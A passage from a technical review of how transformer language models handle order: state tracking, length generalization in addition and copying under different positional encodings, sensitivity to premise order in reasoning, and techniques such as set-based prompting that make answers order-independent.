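| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 5 |

Five documents are too few to rank models with similar scores, and in one of them everyone ended up in their original room. Still, the best reasoning models can clearly track five objects through 1,000 swaps. They use more reasoning tokens as the number of swaps grows, as the theory suggests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically used about 3,100 tokens for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 tokens every time.

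The last column shows that the weaker models could read each swap correctly, so their difficulty was in combining the swaps. It doesn't test how well the models use order over the whole document, because the program combined the swaps in sequence.

Permutations of five objects may be a harder test than most real tasks. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) argue in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* that intermediate levels of difficulty may be more representative. Their benchmark, StateBench, includes tasks in which the values of variables change repeatedly. Lee tested GPT-6 Sol on StateBench items of about 32,000 tokens and found that it got 1 of 30 right at a level that fixed-depth circuits can solve, and none of 30 at the hardest level. A larger token allowance and more reasoning effort raised these scores only to 4 and 1, but the model got 25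 and 27 right when it could write and run a program. A limit on single-pass transformers does not explain these failures, since the model could write out its steps, and the easier level is within that limit anyway.

Writing out steps doesn't help with every kind of running total. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) found that reasoning let models track objects through several times as many changes, but did not change the median limit across 77 models when they counted identical items in a list. Dai and Fan explain that a written note is useful only if the model can find the place in the text it refers to, and identical items don't help it tell one place from another. The total doesn't depend on the order of the items, but a model that could reliably locate the 37th item could resume its count from there. The failure may therefore be partly a problem with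 using position precisely.

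## Arithmetic and copying beyond the training length

Adding long numbers also depends on finding the right place in a text, because each digit of the answer depends on a few specific digits of the question. Copying a string poses the same problem in a simpler form. Researchers use both tasks to study length generalization, which is success on inputs longer than any in training. They can train the same transformer several times and change only how it receives position information, as Press and colleagues did in their test on Wikipedia text.

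### Matching digits by place value

*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example 653 + 49 = 702. It is written as 653 + 049 = 2070, padded with zeros and with the answer reversed, so that the model can start with the ones digit, as people do by hand. The model adds 3 and 9 to get 12 and writes 2. Then 5, 4 and the carried 1 make 10, so it writes 0. Finally, 6, 0 and another carried 1 make 7, so it writes 7, followed by the padding 0.

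The column alone determines which digits belong together. The 5 goes with the 4 only because both are in the tens column. How far back the model must look for a digit also depends on the length of the numbers. When the model writes the ones digit of the answer, the ones digit of the first number is n + 2 tokens back, where n is the number of digits. That is 5 tokens in this sum and 102 in a sum of 100-digit numbers. The distance grows by two tokens with each further column. A rule such as "attend five tokens back" therefore fails when the length changes.

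Without a positional encoding, a masked model needs at least two layers for its predictions to depend on the order of the earlier tokens. Cho and colleagues calculated that such a model with only one layer could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

### Five ways of handling position

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared sine and cosine position vectors, T5's learned position biases, ALiBi, rotary encoding and no encoding. They trained 12-layer models from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition and sorting. For most tasks, they trained on examples of length up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40.

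Within the training lengths, most models were perfect or nearly so. Beyond them, the models without an encoding had the best average rank, closely followed by those with T5's numbers. ALiBi ranked in the middle, while rotary encoding and the sine and cosine vectors did poorly. An average rank shows which method tends to do best, but not by how much or whether it is accurate enough to be useful. In the later addition tests of Cho and colleagues, models without an encoding did not generalise well either.

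Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on program code, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The table shows their perplexity at the end of files of 2,250 to 2,500 tokens, for different amounts of preceding text.

| Tokens of context | No encoding | ALiBi | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.42 |
| 1,400 | 2.16 | 2.36 | 155 |
| 1,600 | 2.86 | 3.70 | 533 |
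| 1,800 | 30.0 | 14.2 | 670 |
| 2,048 | 146 | 44.1 | 750 |

They conclude that the models with ALiBi and with no encoding generalise to about 1,800 tokens, but both had clearly broken down by that point. Leaving out the encoding postponed the failure by a few hundred tokens.

### Encodings made for arithmetic

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that aligning digits is harder for transformers than adding them. Their Abacus embeddings give each digit a learned vector for its position within its number. Numbers are written backwards, so digits with the same place value get the same vector.

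During training, the count starts at a random value between 1 and 100. This trains the vectors for high places even though no number in the training questions has more than 20 digits. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) had also used random positions because longer inputs otherwise contain position values that never occurred in training.

A standard 16-layer model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits got every digit right in 92.9% of sums with longer numbers, up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when McLeish and colleagues also fed the input into every layer and used layers repeatedly. The method worked for numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length.

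The previous record was 2.5 times the training length, set by Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. Their results depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training data. According to McLeish and colleagues, some runs were nearly perfect at 100 digits while others scored 0% at 90.

Cho and colleagues independently developed almost the same method, which they call position coupling. It gives matching digits the same position label. With 6 as the starting label, the example looks like this:

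| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

To write the 7, the model needs the digits labelled 6, which are 6 and 0. It also needs the digits labelled 7 to work out the carry. The question's 5 and 4 add up to 9, but the 0 already in the answer shows that the total was 10, so the model must carry a 1. In a trained one-layer model, Cho and colleagues found one attention head that attended to the digits to be added and another to those needed for the carry.

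A one-layer model trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits kept its median accuracy above 95% on numbers of up to 70 digits. Training on up to 20 digits extended this to 135, and training on up to 30 extended it to 200, the longest length tested. With coupled labels, a one-layer model trained to copy strings of up to 40 digits also copied strings of 300 almost perfectly. Six-layer models with no position encoding, or with an ordinary learned vector for each position, failed on strings even slightly longer than those in training.

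Position coupling also works with rotary encoding. A 12-layer model with ordinary rotary encoding failed just beyond its training length of 40 digits. When the rotation depended on the coupled labels instead of the usual positions, the model generalised much better, up to 100 digits. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Cho and colleagues also varied the rotation speeds at random during training. But both models use the same kind of attention, so permutation equivariance can't explain the first one's failure.

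### Which tasks generalise without special labels

Transformers can often copy strings longer than those in training if no token appears twice. To continue a copy of "d b a c" after writing "b", the model can find "b" in the original and write the token that follows it. This search matches by content and then finds the next token. In "a b a c", however, "a" is followed once by "b" and once by "c", so the model has to determine which "a" it has reached. Copying with repeats therefore requires matching by position, as addition does.

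Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned this difference into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They built on a conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which links length generalization to the existence of a short program in a restricted programming language. The theorem concerns an idealised learner that receives the right answers for all inputs up to half its maximum length, then chooses roughly the simplest masked transformer that fits them.

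They prove that, for a large enough maximum length, this learner also gets the longer inputs right if the task can be solved with attention that matches content at any distance but uses position only to find nearby tokens or follow a repeating pattern. Copying strings without repeated tokens meets this condition, but copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers do not.

The proof of the second part is based on how much information from the first half of a text is needed to compute the second half. If a model uses position only in these limited ways, a summary of the first N tokens that is about C log N bits long is enough to compute everything in the second half, where C is fixed for each model. Copying N random bits requires all N bits, which is more than C log N for long enough strings, so no single model of this kind can copy strings of every length.

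Models trained on lengths of up to 50 and tested on lengths of 101 to 150 succeeded at copying strings without repeated tokens and failed at copying strings with them, as predicted. The theorem doesn't rule out success on tasks outside the class for which it guarantees success. It also applies only to models with learned absolute positional encodings or no positional encoding, so position coupling, which gives distant tokens a shared label, is not a counterexample.

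*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports that with rotary encoding, a rule for selecting a position transfers exactly to new offsets, whereas with absolute encodings it remains tied to the training range. Rotary encoding did poorly in Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests, but those tests used different tasks. A rule based on a fixed distance can transfer perfectly and still be wrong for addition, where the required distance depends on the length of the numbers. Even on the selection task, accuracy declined with length as attention spread over more tokens.

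Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) make the broadest recent comparison in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They combined nine ways of handling position with three model sizes, trained the models on inputs of size 8 to 32, and tested them on inputs up to size 256. No encoding succeeded on every task. Sine and cosine vectors generalised when the model had to return the symbol at a given position, and relative encodings generalised when it had to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and return the next one. None of the 27 combinations, which did not include position coupling, solved binary addition at size 256.

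Binary addition was also difficult when the training and test numbers were the same size. Altabaa and colleagues found that a four-layer rotary model succeeded only on small numbers. On larger numbers, its accuracy varied widely between runs and was still improving with more data, so they attribute the failure to training rather than to what the model can represent.

Changing the training data can also extend the range. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models learned addition alongside longer examples of related tasks, such as adding digits without carrying. They could then often solve sums as long as the related examples, although results again varied between runs.

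### Does a special encoding solve the problem?

One interpretation of these results is that transformers fail at arithmetic only because of a poor choice of positional encoding, which designers can correct. The evidence for addition is strong, since changing the labels raised the usable length to more than six times the training length, and one layer was enough.

The opposing interpretation is that a model which needs a new encoding for each task doesn't handle order in general. Results on sorting support this view. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, using either Abacus embeddings or FIRE, a relative encoding that learns how attention should depend on distance. On numbers of up to 30 digits, accuracy was 69% with Abacus and 55% with FIRE. On lists of up to 30 numbers, it was 10% with Abacus and 21% with FIRE. Abacus helped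 with positions inside a number, which it was designed to encode, but not with positions in a list.

In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) needed two labels per token for sums with a varying number of operands, one for the token's place within a number and one for which number it belonged to. Multiplication needed three. The method also requires a person to know in advance which tokens correspond. Cho and colleagues leave open how to find such labels for ordinary language, where the structure is not explicit.

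The opposing interpretation is more accurate about generality, but it doesn't show that permutation invariance is the cause. Ordinary encodings already give a model the exact order of the digits. Coupled labels also tell it which digits belong together, which is part of the method for solving the problem, much like writing the numbers in columns. Their success shows that training without them often fails to teach a model how to derive the columns from the order at every length.

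Models with order built in may learn some of these rules more easily. Huang and colleagues note that recurrent LSTM networks generalised well on 17 simple formal languages, while transformers succeeded on some and failed on others. However, recurrent models have a different difficulty with copying, because a fixed-size state cannot store arbitrarily long strings.

### Written steps and tools

Writing out intermediate steps makes each prediction simpler, but the model still has to find the right digits for each step. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, written steps improved length generalization only for addition. Cho and colleagues trained models to add several numbers by writing a running total after each one. After training on up to ten numbers of up to ten digits, models with coupled labels had a median accuracy of at least 90% on 30 numbers of 30 digits. With the same written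 steps, models with FIRE or no position encoding failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

In the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, GPT-5, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved most tasks up to size 128 when it could reason in writing, but binary addition was one of the exceptions. A pair of 128-bit numbers is far shorter than the texts GPT-5 can process, so this wasn't a failure to go beyond the training length in the usual sense. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that a language model's training data and the way it splits text into tokens also affect such results.

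A model that can run code can use a program to add numbers, so failures at addition matter much less in practice. The model still has to copy the numbers into the program correctly, and the many repeats in long strings of digits can make this harder. But a 200-digit number is short compared with the contexts of current models. When Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.3-billion-parameter models on the original tasks, the choice of positional encoding made no difference, because the examples were much shorter than the 1,024-token passages used in pretraining.

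## Problems whose answer should not depend on order

The answers to some problems should not depend on the order of the input, unlike the addition of long numbers, where a model has to track each digit's position. The premises "Rex is a dog" and "All dogs are mammals" support the same conclusion in either order, and the right answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't depend on which option comes first. Yet many trained transformers change their answers when such a list is reordered, a mistake that a model that ignored order could not make.

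A model should ignore the order of the premises but not the order of the words inside each one. "If it rains, the match stops" doesn't mean the same as "If the match stops, it rains", although both contain the same words.

### Shuffled premises

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested four language models on logic puzzles with invented words. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Alice is duve" and rules such as "If duve, then dax", and the model has to prove a conclusion. An answer counts as correct only if every step of the proof is valid. The proofs need between 4 and 12 rules, with 200 puzzles for each number. Each puzzle appears with its rules in five different orders, each with 0, 5 or 10 useless rules added, which makes 27,000 prompts.

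Kendall's tau measures the order of the rules as the share of rule pairs in the same order as in the proof minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 when the rules follow the proof's order, −1 when they are reversed and about 0 when they are thoroughly shuffled. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs for puzzles that need 12 rules and contain no unnecessary ones.

| Model | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
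|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that ignored the order of the rules would have the same score in every column. All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them, but other orders affected them differently. GPT-4-turbo did better with reversed rules than with slightly disordered ones, perhaps because a reversed list suits a proof that works backwards from the conclusion.

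The most common error was usually relying on a fact the model had not established. Chen and colleagues explain that the models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and sometimes invented the missing fact when the next rule did not yet apply. For PaLM 2-L, such errors rose from 8.5% of answers when the rules followed the proof's order to 30% when that order was reversed.

A second test used school maths problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills and loses 10 bills on the way home. At home he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it into 5-dollar bills. In the rearranged version, the loss comes last in the text but is still described as happening on the way home, so the answer is still 240 bills. All four models solved the original and failed on the new version. One model subtracted the 10 bills at the end and got 290.

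Over 220 such pairs, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4-turbo and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary rearrangement, because Chen and colleagues searched for orders that made a model fail and used those that left the problem's correct answer unchanged.

### Order effects in people

People's reasoning also depends on the order of premises. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on 383 problems, for each of which a theory of human reasoning predicts a particular mistake. One of the theory's examples is about a card game. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

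It doesn't, because Sally could have a king in either case, but about 60% of people in an earlier experiment said it does. According to the theory, people use the second premise to choose between the alternatives in the first. They keep the one that mentions a king and drop the other too early. If the premises come in the reverse order, people read the fact about Sally before they have any alternatives to drop.

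Reversing the premises removed 20% to 88% of the predicted mistakes, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant in 27 of the 38 models. These percentages are hard to interpret because a model whose answers vary between attempts would also avoid some of its earlier mistakes on a second attempt at the same prompt.

People show similar effects, so a transformer isn't needed to explain them. The models may have learned them from text that people wrote. Chen and colleagues mention this and the left-to-right design of language models as possible causes, but neither study separates the two.

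### Newer models

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how often a model's answer changes when the problem stays the same. Their prompts describe a line of 4 to 1,024 people through premises such as "James is in front of Andrew", and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. They sent each prompt a second time, either unchanged, with the premises reshuffled, or with every premise reworded ("Andrew is behind James"). The table shows the percentage of second answers that were correct and the percentage that matched the first answer.

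| Second prompt | GPT-4.1, accuracy | GPT-4.1, same answer | GPT-5, accuracy | GPT-5, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.4 | 96.4 | 95.0 | 93.7 |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 91.1 |
| Premises reworded, same order | 84.1 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 |

Reshuffling the premises changed only 3 or 4 more answers per hundred than repeating the prompt did, while rewording had a much larger effect. This is a milder test than the logic puzzles because the premises were already in random order, so it doesn't show whether a helpful order still raises accuracy. The question also has a shortcut, since it always concerns the two people at the ends of the line, and any single premise about either one is enough to answer it.

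GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting in these tests. With GPT-5.4, a later model, Jiang and Zhai varied the amount of reasoning and compared the answers to each prompt and to a version that was both reshuffled and partly reworded. The answers matched 79.2% of the time without reasoning, 96.0% with a little and 99.4% at the highest setting. In a separate test with 2,048 people, they matched only 67% of the time even at the highest setting. That test also distributed the rewording differently, so length may not be the cause of the lower rate.

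Models can exploit the order of a list without being told to. In the same project, an early version of the prompts accidentally listed the people's names in the order in which they stood. Qwen3.5-27B, which had no special training for the task, scored 90.5% with these lists and 77.3% with shuffled ones. A smaller model trained on the ordered lists scored 100% with them and 62.3% without them.

*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that shuffling the 20 answer options in multiple-choice questions changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. When the most likely options kept their places and letters and only the others moved, 15.3% and 6.0% of the answers still changed, even though the models gave those other options almost no probability. A bias towards certain letters or positions therefore does not seem to fully explain the effect. The paper proposes a remedy, Runoff,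 which leaves the unlikely options out of the final comparison.

Order also affects reasoning models on problems that ask whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found a significant effect for every type of problem it tested. For one type, shuffling helped, apparently because adjacent related conditions had suggested a misleading pattern.

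Once a model has done the reasoning, the order of the steps may hardly matter. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished chains of reasoning and asked models to extract the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not change. A finished chain already contains the intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to derive them in sequence.

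### Correct answers without blindness

A model can give the same answer whatever the order of its input and still represent the orders differently. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) tested 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a list that includes F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2 and irrelevant entries. Each of the 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders.

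Tao then measured how far apart the models' internal vectors were for different orders, compared with how much they varied between problems in the same order. Models with higher accuracy separated the orders more clearly, though one might expect the best models to have the most similar vectors for all orders. The rank correlations were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task, but the last was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for model size.

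The correlations show that accuracy on shuffled problems doesn't mean the model ignores order. This makes sense because the model needs positions to match each function with its input and output. However, the correlations don't show that separating the orders improves reasoning.

### Restoring a shuffled list

A model could make its answers independent of order by sorting the premises into a standard order before using them. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studied an easier version in which the input includes instructions for undoing the shuffle. For example, the model receives the numbers 3, 1, 2 and then the list C, A, B. The numbers mean that C belongs third, A first and B second, so the model has to produce A, B, C.

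They prove that a transformer with a causal mask, whatever its depth and weights, cannot do this for every list if it has to store the result at the positions of the input. Undoing a shuffle always requires moving at least one item to an earlier place. In the example, A has to move from second place to first, but the mask prevents information from flowing to earlier positions. This same mask supplies information about order to models without positional encodings.

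Without the mask, two layers are enough. The first labels each item with the number of the position where it belongs, and the second copies each item to the position with that number.

Alur and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on lists of ten items, where each item was a row of ten random zeros and ones. The mean squared error was about 2.5 with the mask and 0.00015 without it. An error of 2.5 is chance level, because guessing 0.5 for every entry gives an error of 0.25 per entry, or 2.5 per row.

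The proof alone does not explain a score as low as chance. If the model gives its answer at the same positions as the shuffled list, the mask hides only the items that have to move earlier. In a random shuffle of ten items, an average of 55% of the items would still be visible where they are needed. The chance-level score suggests that the model either had to answer at positions before the list or did not learn the partial solution in training.

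The proof assumes a simplified, attention-only transformer, a separate label for each position, and a particular input format. Its condition on where the result goes matters more for language models. A model that writes out the restored list produces new tokens after the input, and the mask lets those tokens attend to the whole input.

Alur and colleagues propose a remedy for masked models that uses the same fact. They add one blank token per list item after the list, and prove that two masked layers can then restore the order at those tokens. It doesn't matter what the blank tokens contain. Alur and colleagues conjecture that reasoning tokens may help language models partly by providing this extra space, regardless of their content.

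### Where the sensitivity comes from

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) removed the sources of order directly. They trained small four-layer transformers to predict the next flip of a biased coin from the flips so far, a task where only the numbers of heads and tails matter. The models differed in their positional encoding, and each predicted from a pooled summary that ignores order if there is no encoding.

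They then shuffled the flips 500 times and measured the variance of the predictions. Without a positional encoding, the variance was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error. With learned vectors, sine and cosine vectors, rotary encoding or ALiBi, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. That is at least 25 million times as large, but still very small. If the variance refers to probabilities, a typical shuffle moved the prediction by no more than about 0.1 percentage points.

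The first result follows from the proof of equivariance. Chlon and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity to order comes from the encoding, not the architecture. That conclusion is too broad for language models, because their causal mask also conveys order.

They also changed the position numbers in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt contained 16 examples in varying order, and every example received the same position numbers. On a prediction task where order is irrelevant, the variance fell from 0.0051 to 0.00024. They kept the mask, which may explain the remaining variance. The model's loss, the average of −log p for the correct answer, rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636.

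On a control task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660. Removing positions from the whole model is therefore not a solution, because they cause unwanted variation in one task but carry necessary information in another.

Averaging the model's predictions over several orders is safer. Suppose the correct answer gets a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in another. The average loss across the two orders is 0.40, while the loss of the averaged probability, 0.7, is 0.36. The loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the average loss across orders, but each order requires a separate run.

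The gain from averaging can be small. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order, so order was evidently not the main cause of its errors.

### Prompts with unordered parts

Set-Based Prompting removes the order from chosen parts of a prompt and keeps the order of the rest. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for pretrained transformers. The method changes the position numbers and the attention mask but not the weights. For example, the two drinks in the prompt "Choose: tea, hot milk. Answer:" should form an unordered set. This example ignores punctuation and treats each word as one token.

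| Token | Usual position | New position | Tokens it can attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | 1 | 1 | Choose |
| tea | 2 | 2 | Choose, tea |
| hot | 3 | 2 | Choose, hot |
| milk | 4 | 3 | Choose, hot, milk |
| Answer | 5 | 4 | all five |

Both options start at position 2, and neither can attend to the other. If they swap places in the prompt, every token keeps its new position number and can attend to the same tokens as before. Attention adds up the same terms in a different order, so the output at "Answer" is the same. Inside the second option, "hot" still comes before "milk". The output therefore depends on the order of the words within each option but not on the order of the options, as these tasks require.

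The guarantee depends on the same symmetry that critics call a weakness of transformers. The method removes order dependence, which would be unnecessary if ordinary language models already ignored order.

The method reduces accuracy because the model never saw repeated position numbers in training and can compare the options only in the tokens that follow them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that on multiple-choice tests, the method usually changed accuracy no more than reordering the options in a normal prompt did. Accuracy could suffer more on problems whose premises build on one another, since the model processes each premise without access to the others.

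Brown and McIlroy (2025) note in *Order Independence With Finetuning* that the unfamiliar format can lower a model's performance, but fine-tuning can reduce this loss. They trained models on prompts in that format, which significantly improved accuracy on MMLU and on two multiple-choice tests not used in training, while preserving the models' broader language abilities.
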